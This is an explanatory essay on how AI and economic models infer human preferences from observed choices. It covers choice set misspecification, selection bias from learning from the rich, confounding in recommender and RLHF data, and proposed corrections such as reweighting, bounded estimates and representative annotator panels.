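P(*c* | *C*) is the chance that the person chooses *c* from the set *C*. exp(*x*) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Σ adds up the same term for every option *c′* in *C*, including *c* itself, so that the chances total 1. The number *b* measures how reliably the person picks what she values most. If *b* is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best option. Economists call this the logit model, and AI researchers call people who fit it "Boltzmann-rational".

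The fourth step uses Bayes' rule to compare two hypotheses. The program multiplies the prior odds of the first against the second by the ratio of the observed choice's probability under the first to its probability under the second.

The program's calculation includes the options a person did not choose, so the program will misread the choice if it lists the wrong ones. Researchers know the options when they ask someone to pick between two, but they have to guess them when they watch her go about her life. Jeon and colleagues warned that a wrong guess could lead to worse inferences.

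### Three people on a bus

Suppose three people take the bus to work because they have no car, but the program assumes they could have driven. Let the bus have a value of 0 and *b* be 1. The program starts by treating two hypotheses as equally likely. Either all three people value driving at 2 and would rather drive, or all three value it at −2 and would rather take the bus.

1. If they value the car at 2, the chance that each takes the bus is exp(0) ÷ (exp(0) + exp(2)) = 1 ÷ 8.39, or about 0.119.
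2. If they value it at −2, the chance is exp(0) ÷ (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 1 ÷ 1.135, or about 0.881.
3. Each passenger therefore multiplies the odds that they dislike cars by 0.881 ÷ 0.119, or about 7.39.
4. Three passengers bring the odds to 7.39³, or about 403 to 1, which is a probability of about 99.8%.

If the program had accounted for the fact that the passengers could only take the bus, the probability of their taking it would have been 1 under both hypotheses, and the odds would have stayed even. These journeys are therefore no evidence about whether the passengers like cars.

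More data of the same kind makes the mistake worse. After ten such passengers, the odds would be nearly 500 million to one. A council that relied on this program might cancel a scheme to help people buy cars because it believed nobody wanted cars.

This error is called *choice set misspecification*, which means assuming that people chose from options other than those they had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan gave an early account of it in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). In their example, a shop sells a cheap, plain pack of peanuts and an expensive, flashy pack with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The shopper could have afforded the cheap pack, so people's options can be narrower than they look even when money isn't the constraint.

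Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by whether the best option on either list was really available to the person, and by how the robot's list differed from the real one. They tested each class on four small simulated grids, where a robot had to get from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. The routes crossed varying amounts of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on a randomly chosen list, and the robot inferred her preferences using a different list. *Regret* is how much worse the robot's route was, by the person's true values, than the route it would have taken with the right list.

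| Class | Was the best option available to the person? | The robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options she lacked | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options she lacked | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the wrong list usually didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change its route. In A2 the error even helped slightly on average. Similarly, if the three bus passengers really did dislike cars, the program would be right by accident.

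The rare failures could be severe. Regret reached 24.7 in one B3 case but never exceeded 1.7 in A3 or B2. In one example, the simulated person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava than hers, so the robot inferred that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, when she wanted the opposite.

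If the bus passengers would rather drive, they belong in B2, which looks fairly mild in the table. Freedman and colleagues explain that the program's list in B2 includes everything the person could have done, so it normally includes something worse than what she chose. But if the bus was her only option, it is the worst thing on the list, and the program infers the opposite of the truth, as in B3. Poor people probably have only one option more often than others do.

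Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure what options people have may do better to assume too many than too few. This is reasonable if the best option is usually available, but riskier for learning what poor people want, since they often can't afford what they would most like.

These were toy worlds with random lists, so the figures don't show how often such failures would happen in practice. Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake on a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so missed one that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. This mistake alone produced a regret of 0.666, well above the average for B2.

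Later work is mixed on how much such mistakes matter. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in a program's model of human behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward it infers. However, they had to construct these cases deliberately, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Better knowledge of people's options should therefore usually help, even if it is imperfect.

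### Differences that people don't notice

Since 2021, some of this research has moved from robots to the training of AI models on human judgements. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The standard choice model with two options then turns these picks into a score for each answer. The choice set may be uncertain even though both answers are on the screen, because people can fail to notice an option in front of them, as the peanut shopper showed.

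Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, one answer may contain a subtle falsehood that few readers have time to check. If readers' revealed preferences then split almost evenly, the standard model treats the answers as nearly equal, although their considered preferences, formed after spotting the mistake, might all favor the true answer.

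Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even if the majority is right about every pair. Suppose that answer A is the best and C the worst, but that A's advantages are hard to see. Out of 100 readers for each pair, 52 prefer A to B, 52 prefer A to C, and 70 prefer B to C. A wins both of its comparisons but gets only 104 votes in total, while B gets 118. The standard model ranks answers by total votes when every pair has the same number of readers, so it puts B first.

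More readers wouldn't fix this ranking, because the same percentages would give the same result. Even where extra judgements do help, Xing shows that the number needed rises with the square of the inattention, so if people attend half as closely to a difference, a program needs about four times as many judgements to detect it.

Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. The votes contained circular patterns, such as model A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, that were stronger than chance would explain. Giving each model a single score can't reproduce these patterns. Uneven attention would cause them, but so would groups of voters with different tastes, so the votes alone don't show that people missed something.

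People's choices also depend on what they expect to happen as a result. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that changing participants' beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. Someone might want a robot to take the short path along a cliff if she thinks it never slips, but the long path if she thinks it sometimes does. A program that didn't know her beliefs could wrongly infer that she had come to like longer paths.

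### Learning only from the rich

A designer who wanted to avoid the mistake about the bus passengers might decide to learn only from people who can afford nearly anything. Suppose that 10% of people prefer acquiring more to having more leisure, and 90% prefer the reverse. People who prefer acquisition have a 10% chance of becoming rich, and the others have a 0.1% chance. In a population of a million:

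1. 100,000 people prefer acquisition, and 10,000 of them become rich.
2. 900,000 people prefer leisure, and 900 of them become rich.
3. Of the 10,900 rich people, 10,000 choose acquisition, which is about 92%.

This time the program is right about people's options, since every rich person could have chosen leisure, but it would still be badly wrong about people in general. Fitting the standard model to the choices of the rich, with *b* at 1, would give acquisition a value about 2.4 higher than leisure. The same calculation for the whole population gives a value about 2.2 lower. Observing more rich people would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong estimate.

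The result depends on how much a taste for acquisition helps people get rich. This example uses an invented figure, that the taste makes people 100 times as likely to get rich. People with this taste would still make up more than half of the rich if it made them just over nine times as likely to get rich. The German millionaires' high tolerance of risk suggests that some selection of this kind happens, but it doesn't show how strong the selection is for a taste for acquisition.

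In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) studied the general form of this problem. *Choice set confounding* is the error that arises when people's options depend on what they already prefer. They proved that the people who face a given choice set are a fair guide to everyone if either people's options don't depend on who they are or everyone has the same preferences. Lottery winners come close to meeting the first condition, at least as a guide to other players, but people who built their own fortunes probably meet neither.

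In their example, a quarter of people are cat people and the rest are dog people. Given a choice of pet, cat people take a dog a quarter of the time and dog people three-quarters of the time. Nobody takes a fish. Whether or not a shop sold fish, 62.5% of people would choose a dog there if everyone went. But because dog people usually visit shops that also sell fish and cat people usually visit shops that don't, an observer would see customers choosing a dog 70% of the time in shops with fish and 50% in shops without. He might wrongly conclude that the sight of a fish makes people want a dog.

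Tomlinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in surveys of how San Francisco residents travel. Of 1,661 people who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport to work, 72% drove alone. Of 829 people who had those options and could also cycle, 83% drove alone. The people who could cycle probably differed from the others in ways that also made them drive more, since being able to cycle is unlikely to make people keener to drive.

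To check, the researchers compared models in which the available options could change how much people liked each option with models in which they couldn't. The first kind fitted the data much better until the researchers accounted for the travellers' characteristics. Then the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, both for journeys to work and for shopping trips. This suggests that the available options had reflected the travellers' characteristics rather than changed their preferences.

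In data on hotel bookings from the travel website Expedia, by contrast, the apparent influence of the other hotels on the list remained after similar adjustments. Either the influence was real, or the website's data on customers, such as how many children they were travelling with, was too limited to account for their tastes. But low prices seemed to matter much less to customers once the researchers reweighted the data to allow for how the site picked hotels for each of them. Someone who sees only hotels that suit her may well take the cheapest, even if she would pay more to avoid an unsuitable one.

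A program can make this error and still appear to work well. Tomlinson and colleagues ran simulations in which people's options depended more and more on their tastes. Most of the models they tried got better at predicting new choices made under the same conditions, but worse at predicting what people would choose from random options. A program that had learned only from the rich might also predict other rich people's choices very well, and its designers would discover the problem only if they tested it on people who aren't rich.

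### The same problem in newer systems

Websites that recommend products create this kind of confounding all the time, because they choose what to show people by guessing what they like. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) warns that a program that ignores this will confuse what people have come across with what they enjoy. Keeping better records doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to show that common engineering practices lead systems to ignore information they have recorded, which has much the same effect as never recording it.

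In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) found a similar problem in the data used to train AI models on human judgements. People often write their own questions and then judge the answers. Doctors, for example, may ask more technical questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. A program trained on their judgements can't easily learn whether technical answers are better for everyone who asks such a question or only for doctors.

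To test how much this matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a well-known set of ratings of AI answers. One group of judges had asked for help and rated the answers for helpfulness, while another had tried to provoke harmful answers and rated them for harmlessness. The researchers also used artificial ratings that applied each standard to the other group's questions, and varied how often these appeared in the training data.

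When the training data had no mismatched cases, the programs still predicted ratings well for the usual pairings, but on mismatched cases they were right slightly less than 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Accuracy improved as the researchers added mismatched cases. Because those ratings were artificial, the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is among real users. The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to use data in which only rich people have fortunes to infer what poor people would do with one.

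### Why neither the poor nor the rich are enough

Human desires are therefore hard to learn from behaviour. Poor people are numerous and may have fairly typical tastes, but they have too few options to show them. Rich people can show more of what they want because they have many more options, but they are unrepresentative, and tend to be more so the richer they are.

The bus passengers show how avoiding one error can lead to the other. Suppose the program's designers drop everyone who doesn't own a car from the data. The program now learns only from people who could have driven, and it finds that most of them drive. But people who like driving are more likely to buy a car, so the program, which used to underestimate how much people like cars, may now overestimate it. The San Francisco data carry the same risk, since they include driving as an option only for people who had a driving licence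 and a car in the household.

The designers could instead keep the passengers and list only the options they had used. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, proved that a list of a person's past choices can stand in for the unknown list of her real options, as long as those options and her tastes stay the same and she has made enough choices. For people who have only ever taken the bus, the list would contain only the bus. The program would no longer infer that they disliked cars, but it would have no evidence of whether they liked them.

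In *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, Wang (2026) proves that any pattern of choices could come from perfectly rational people whose options depend on their preferences, so an observer can't rule this out from the choices alone. Tomlinson and colleagues had shown something similar using the standard choice model, but they mostly relied on personal details about the choosers to correct for it. Wang's main advance is to calculate what an observer can learn without those details, from how often people face each choice set and what they choose from it.

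The answer is a range, and its width depends on how many people had a real choice. In Wang's example, half of a food delivery app's users love sushi and half love pizza. The app mostly shows a third, expensive restaurant to the sushi lovers, and nobody orders from it. Users who see the third restaurant order sushi 90% of the time, and those who don't see it order sushi 10% of the time. Even so, an observer can work out that 50% of all users would order sushi if shown only the first two restaurants, and between 45% and 50% would if shown all three. The range is narrow because every user could choose between sushi and pizza, so every order showed which one they preferred.

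Wang's method gives a much less useful answer for the million people in the example about acquisition and leisure. Suppose only the 10,900 rich people can choose between the two, and everyone else has to take whatever work they can get. The choices of the rich prove that at least 1% of the population prefers acquisition and at least 0.09% prefers leisure. The true share who prefer acquisition could be anything from 1% to 99.91%. The program's confident estimate of 92% relied on the assumption that the rich were typical.

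Other recent work supports the view that behaviour alone often can't settle what people want. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, choice data generally give only upper and lower limits for what people would choose from a set of options they have never faced. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that how accurately a program can learn a person's values depends on how often she has been in different situations, and few people have had to decide what to do with a billion dollars.

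Knowing how people make decisions would help a program infer their desires from their choices, but it generally can't work out both the desires and the decision-making from behaviour alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) credits this result to Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved it in 2018. A woman who takes the bus may prefer it to driving, may have no car, or may have forgotten that her neighbour offered her a lift. All three explanations fit her behaviour, so the program needs other information to choose between them.

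## How can desires be inferred from people with unequal options?

A program can correct for unequal options if its designers know how people came to have them. One method is *reweighting*, which means counting some people more heavily than others. In the example of the million people, a program that looked only at the rich concluded that about 92% of people preferred acquisition, because people with that taste had a 10% chance of becoming rich, against 0.1% for everyone else. To correct this, it can give each rich person a weight of one divided by that person's chance of becoming rich:

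1. The 10,000 rich people who choose acquisition each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, so they stand for 100,000 people.
2. The 900 who choose leisure each get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000, so they stand for 900,000 people.
3. Acquisition's share is now 100,000 out of 1,000,000, which is the true 10%.

The correction works because the chances are given in the example. Real designers would have to estimate how much a taste for acquisition helps people get rich, and they can't do that from the choices of the rich alone. Tomlinson and colleagues instead estimate each person's chance of facing a given choice set from recorded details, such as how many children a hotel guest is travelling with. This works only if people with the same recorded details have the same chance of facing each choice set, whatever their tastes, and that chance is never zero.

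These conditions are plausible for hotel bookings, because the website chooses which hotels to show based on details that researchers may be able to obtain. Wealth isn't distributed this way. Two students may have the same age, grades and parents, but if one badly wants to be rich, she is more likely to become rich. Weights that ignored this difference would correct too little. Lotteries avoid the problem because the organisers know every ticket's chance of winning.

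Reweighting also makes estimates unstable. A researcher who interviewed ten of the rich people at random would have a 42% chance of meeting nobody who preferred leisure, in which case the researcher would conclude that everyone preferred acquisition. If one of the ten preferred leisure, the weighted estimate of the share who preferred acquisition would drop from 100% to 8%. And if nobody who preferred leisure had ever become rich, no weighting could correct for their absence from the data.

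### Accepting a range of answers

A more modest approach is to treat people's options as unknown and work out which preferences their choices rule out. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that everyone had some minimum number of options. People's options may otherwise depend on their tastes in any way.

They applied this to 111,890 American households that had bought car insurance. Each had picked one of five deductibles (the part of a repair bill that the household pays itself), ranging from $100 to $1,000. A household might not have considered all five. For example, a sales agent might have quoted only some of them, or a family without savings might have dismissed $1,000. The researchers assumed that each household had at least three to choose from.

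A household that chose its fourth favourite deductible must have lacked the three it liked better. That would leave it at most two options, which contradicts the assumption that it had at least three. So every household must have chosen one of its three favourites. This is weaker than the usual conclusion, that each household chose its favourite of all five, but it still rules out some preferences.

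Barseghyan and colleagues measured dislike of risk as the amount a household would pay, on top of the average loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. They put the mean between $62 and $307. They also tried two models that made specific assumptions about how households came to have their options and treated those options as unrelated to tastes. One gave a range of $115 to $117, and the other $211 to $216. These narrow ranges can't both be right, and their precision comes largely from the assumptions, so the wide range is easier to believe.

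The method fails for people who may have had only one option. Barseghyan and colleagues show that it can allow for some of these people if researchers know the largest share of people they could make up. Among poor people that share may be large, and the range will then be wide, as it was for the million people.

### Assuming that people could have done less

Robot designers face the same difficulty when people can't physically show a robot what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants the cup upright, but the controls are awkward, and even her best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes she could have made any movement will infer that she likes spilling coffee, because most other movements would have spilled less.

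The solution is for the robot to deliberately underestimate what she could have done. It compares her attempt only with similar or simpler movements, such as the same movement with a few random slips or with fewer changes of direction. Most of these would have spilled more, so the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if people always choose the best option they have, underestimating their options is safer in the worst case than overestimating them. A robot that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong goal, whereas one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing. The researchers also tested their method on ten students, who each taught a robot three tasks under difficult conditions. It inferred the students' goals more accurately than two rival methods, and the students preferred it.

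Freedman and colleagues gave the opposite advice, which suits people who usually have their best option available, while the cautious method suits people who often don't, including, in some respects, famous people. A program that used the cautious method on the film star who bought an island would exclude walking down the street unrecognised from her options. It might infer that she prefers the island to a smaller house with a lower wall, but not that she dislikes walking down the street.

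A simpler life is much harder to define than a simpler joystick movement. Watching people for longer doesn't solve this, because they seldom do things they dislike, even when they could. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a fairly rational user can either tilt the cup or flip it over, the chance of seeing her flip it even once in 50 attempts is at most 29%. The method also doesn't correct for selection, so a cautious program that watched only founders would learn only what founders want.

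### Dollars or people?

Even if a program knew everyone's options, its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each person. If the program learned what people want from total sales, it would weight people by how much they spend. In a group where one person spends $1,000,000 a year and 999 people spend $1,000 each, that one person would get more than half the weight, because the others together spend only $999,000.

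Statisticians who measure inflation have argued for decades about how to weight households that spend different amounts. Martin (2022) explains in *Democratic Aggregation* that most consumer price indexes weight each household's inflation rate by its share of all spending. Economists call these weights "plutocratic", and call equal weights for every household "democratic". For example, one household in a group of 1,000 might account for half of all spending. If prices rose by 10% for that household and stayed the same for the other 999, plutocratic inflation would be 5% and democratic inflation 0.01%.

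In practice the two kinds of index are much closer. Martin estimates that equal weights would have made the main American index rise about 0.08 percentage points a year faster between 2002 and 2021. The two agree whenever the goods that rich people buy rise in price about as fast as everything else, however different those goods are. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that rich and poor households want similar things.

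Martin thinks that plutocratic weights may suit a measure of the whole economy, and that equal weights are attractive for a measure of what consumers experience. Britain's Office for National Statistics uses plutocratic weights in its main consumer price indexes and equal weights in its Household Costs Indices. Money is also a reasonable weight in other cases, such as when donors pool their money and divide it among charities. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (2026) gives each of these donors influence in proportion to what he put in.

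Counting dollars is a poor way to learn what people in general want. It gives the rich extra weight for having more money, although a dollar spent by a rich person usually shows less about how strongly they want something. Democratic price indexes partly correct for this by averaging households' budget shares for each item, so that each household counts equally. But equal weighting can't show what people would have bought with more money.

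One alternative to equal weights is to give extra weight to people who are badly off. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), people chose between gambles over life satisfaction without knowing what their own position would be. The study infers from their choices that they were averse to inequality, which gives some support to this alternative. However, a person may avoid gambles with unequal outcomes only because she fears ending up at the bottom herself.

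In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) give priority to people whose preferences an AI system predicts badly. Their system uses AI guesses for most judgements and collects a limited number from people. In one setting they tested, someone whose preferences the AI predicts no better than a coin toss gets about 2.4 times the priority of someone it predicts very well. When human judgements replaced 20% of the guesses, the system closed 75% to 86% of the gap in accuracy between training on guesses alone and training on true answers alone. But people can be hard to predict without being poor, so a billionaire with unusual preferences could count as disadvantaged by this standard.

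### Whose judgements train AI models?

Today's AI models learn about preferences mainly from judgements of written answers, so what they learn depends more on the people who make those judgements than on what the very wealthy buy. Outsiders know little about who makes the judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists "Who is completing the data?" among the field's open questions. It adds that because companies keep their work private, outsiders can't check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions given to the people judging.

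Public collections are easier to examine. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one, RLHFlow, which combines eight sets of comparisons. GPT-4, an older AI model, judged at least 45% of the roughly 796,000 comparisons, and another 93,000 came from the discussion website Reddit. A model trained on this collection therefore learns partly from people's preferences and partly from GPT-4's judgements.

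The human judges are seldom typical either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a system trained on the pooled judgements of unrepresentative contractors does not learn "society's preferences". In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested a remedy borrowed from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery to resemble the population. They drew 145 judges from a large pool so that the panel matched American adults on age, gender, education and four other characteristics. They also counted each person equally, however many comparisons that person had made.

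Models trained only on the panel's judgements came closest to a set of 75 principles collected from a separate, representative group of Americans. Weighting everyone in the pool by their chance of selection worked less well, but still better than ordinary training. The seven characteristics did not include income or wealth, so a panel could match the population on all of them and still include hardly anyone who was very poor or very rich.

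How representative judges need to be depends on why designers consult them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that if judges merely apply the designers' standards to more cases, designers should expect to choose people like themselves. If judges supply evidence, such as which answers would hurt someone, variety matters more than exact proportions. If they have a right to decide how the system behaves, fairness requires them to represent the public. Someone who wants to learn what people desire needs evidence, and so can reasonably include a larger share of rich or very poor people than the population contains.

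A representative panel is still of limited use if its members' answers don't reflect real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent judges from the data, the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that inconsistent answers can change what a model learns. The remaining judges weren't necessarily right, though, since a person can be consistently careless.

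### Asking people, or asking a language model

Questions can cover options that people have never had, so researchers ask about lottery prizes of $100 billion. But someone who has never thought about such a sum is especially likely to make up an answer on the spot. A citizens' assembly might bring answers closer to people's considered preferences, because members hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. But discussion can't give people the experience of being rich, and confident speakers may sway the rest.

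Observing people's behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal their desires better than asking them does. Economists often estimate how much people value staying alive from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) objects that these data come from people with unrepresentative preferences, and that people are bad at judging small risks of death. A man who becomes a logger for slightly higher wages may fear death less than most people do, so inferring the value of life from loggers has the same weakness as inferring human desires from billionaires.

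Abdel Haq and colleagues wrote 28 life stories and asked 2,907 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. The stories described work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. Because they also assigned the choices at random, nobody's options depended on their tastes. They then gave the same choices to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 before the human results were public, so the model couldn't have copied them.

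GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair of lives agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The model's correlation with a person was 0.33, or 0.36 when it reasoned before answering. Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. They made the same choice only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again about four weeks later. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate that the model picked the life that most people truly preferred in 86% to 92% of pairs.

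The model was less reliable at predicting how much people would give up for what they want. Without reasoning, its valuations of a longer life and freedom from hardship at work were within 50% of those implied by the human answers. With reasoning, they were off by 50% to 150%, even though the model predicted choices slightly better. When it answered without reasoning, the order of the stories also affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

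This is good evidence that language models can cheaply estimate what a typical American prefers among ordinary lives. They seem much worse at predicting what particular people prefer. Giving the model a respondent's age, gender and family situation, and even their answers to questions about money, work and risk, did not meaningfully improve its predictions. The stories included no billionaires. Each character's income was within a third of what was usual for their job, and the usual incomes for the two jobs in a pair differed at most fivefold. A model's answers about enormous wealth might reflect the distortions in what journalists have written about the rich.

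Abdel Haq and colleagues concede that they can't be certain whether the model recovers people's preferences or reproduces their biases. If most people overestimate how much they would enjoy a high-status job, a model that predicts their choices perfectly will include the same error.

### Separating wants from mistakes

Mistakes of this kind are a problem for every method that relies on behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a program that could predict exactly what a person will do in every situation couldn't determine what she wants.

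In their framework, an explanation of behaviour combines a reward with a *planner*, which is the way the person turns her wants into actions, including any errors she makes. Suppose a billionaire works eighty hours a week. Each of these explanations fits:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants the opposite, and always fails.
- She wants nothing at all, and would act the same way whatever she wanted.
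- She wants to see more of her family, but anxiety keeps her at the office.

More observations can't rule any of these out, because each can be made to fit whatever she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do in such cases, doesn't help either. A program that already describes her behaviour in full needs only a few more lines of code to represent her as always succeeding, always failing or wanting nothing. The explanation about anxiety needs much more detail, such as when the anxiety strikes and how strong it is. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is almost exactly as simple, in which both her wants and her way of pursuing them are reversed.

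Some of this depends on what "simple" means. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program, and admit that someone could design a programming language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. They also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are more complex. But the mirror-image explanation remains in any reasonable language, and a program that acted on it would try to give people the opposite of what they want.

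People still manage to understand one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about what human beings are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that programs will need such assumptions too. The standard choice model already makes one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose what they value more. The proof therefore shows that designers must supply these assumptions rather than leave the program to discover them, not that learning from behaviour is hopeless. Asking the billionaire what she wants also requires assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

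One approach is to assume that people use their limited time, memory and attention sensibly, so that many of their errors are reasonable shortcuts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends this. Armstrong and Mindermann had already doubted a version that treats people's biases as efficient in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely hard to apply, and pointed out that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution favours. For example, a man who uses contraception is deliberately avoiding having children, even though evolution favours reproduction.

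### Should AI systems aim at preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that designers should stop treating preferences as the target. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may have no settled ranking when those values conflict. A woman who must choose between her career and caring for her father may have no preference, and any scores a program gave the two options would then be made up. Preferences also change over time and from one setting to another. Adding them up across people can also hide deep disagreements about what is acceptable.

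"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards that fit its social role, rather than people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. An AI assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do. This would make the lives of the rich much less important to the design of AI systems. Even if billionaires' choices revealed that everyone wants higher status than their neighbours, it wouldn't follow that a good assistant should help them get it.

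But a good assistant still has to know what its user wants. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight to Washington needs an agent that knows she hates long layovers, and no general standard for assistants includes that fact. So preferences are still necessary evidence, even if they are not the target. Negotiation doesn't solve the problem of unequal options either. People who can't afford a day off work will find it harder to take part than companies with lawyers will, and people who have never had much may ask for too little.

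Later work takes both paths. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues for richer descriptions of value than preferences, and for aligning institutions along with AI systems. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps preferences but restricts what a system may do with them. Its method finds the behaviour that produces the greatest total welfare without harming any person or group beyond a set limit, and is applied to real human preferences on questions such as who should receive a donated kidney. The limit could protect a poor minority from a policy that a rich majority would enjoy. But somebody still has to set the limit, and a system that learned people's preferences from choices they made with few options may underestimate the harm to them.
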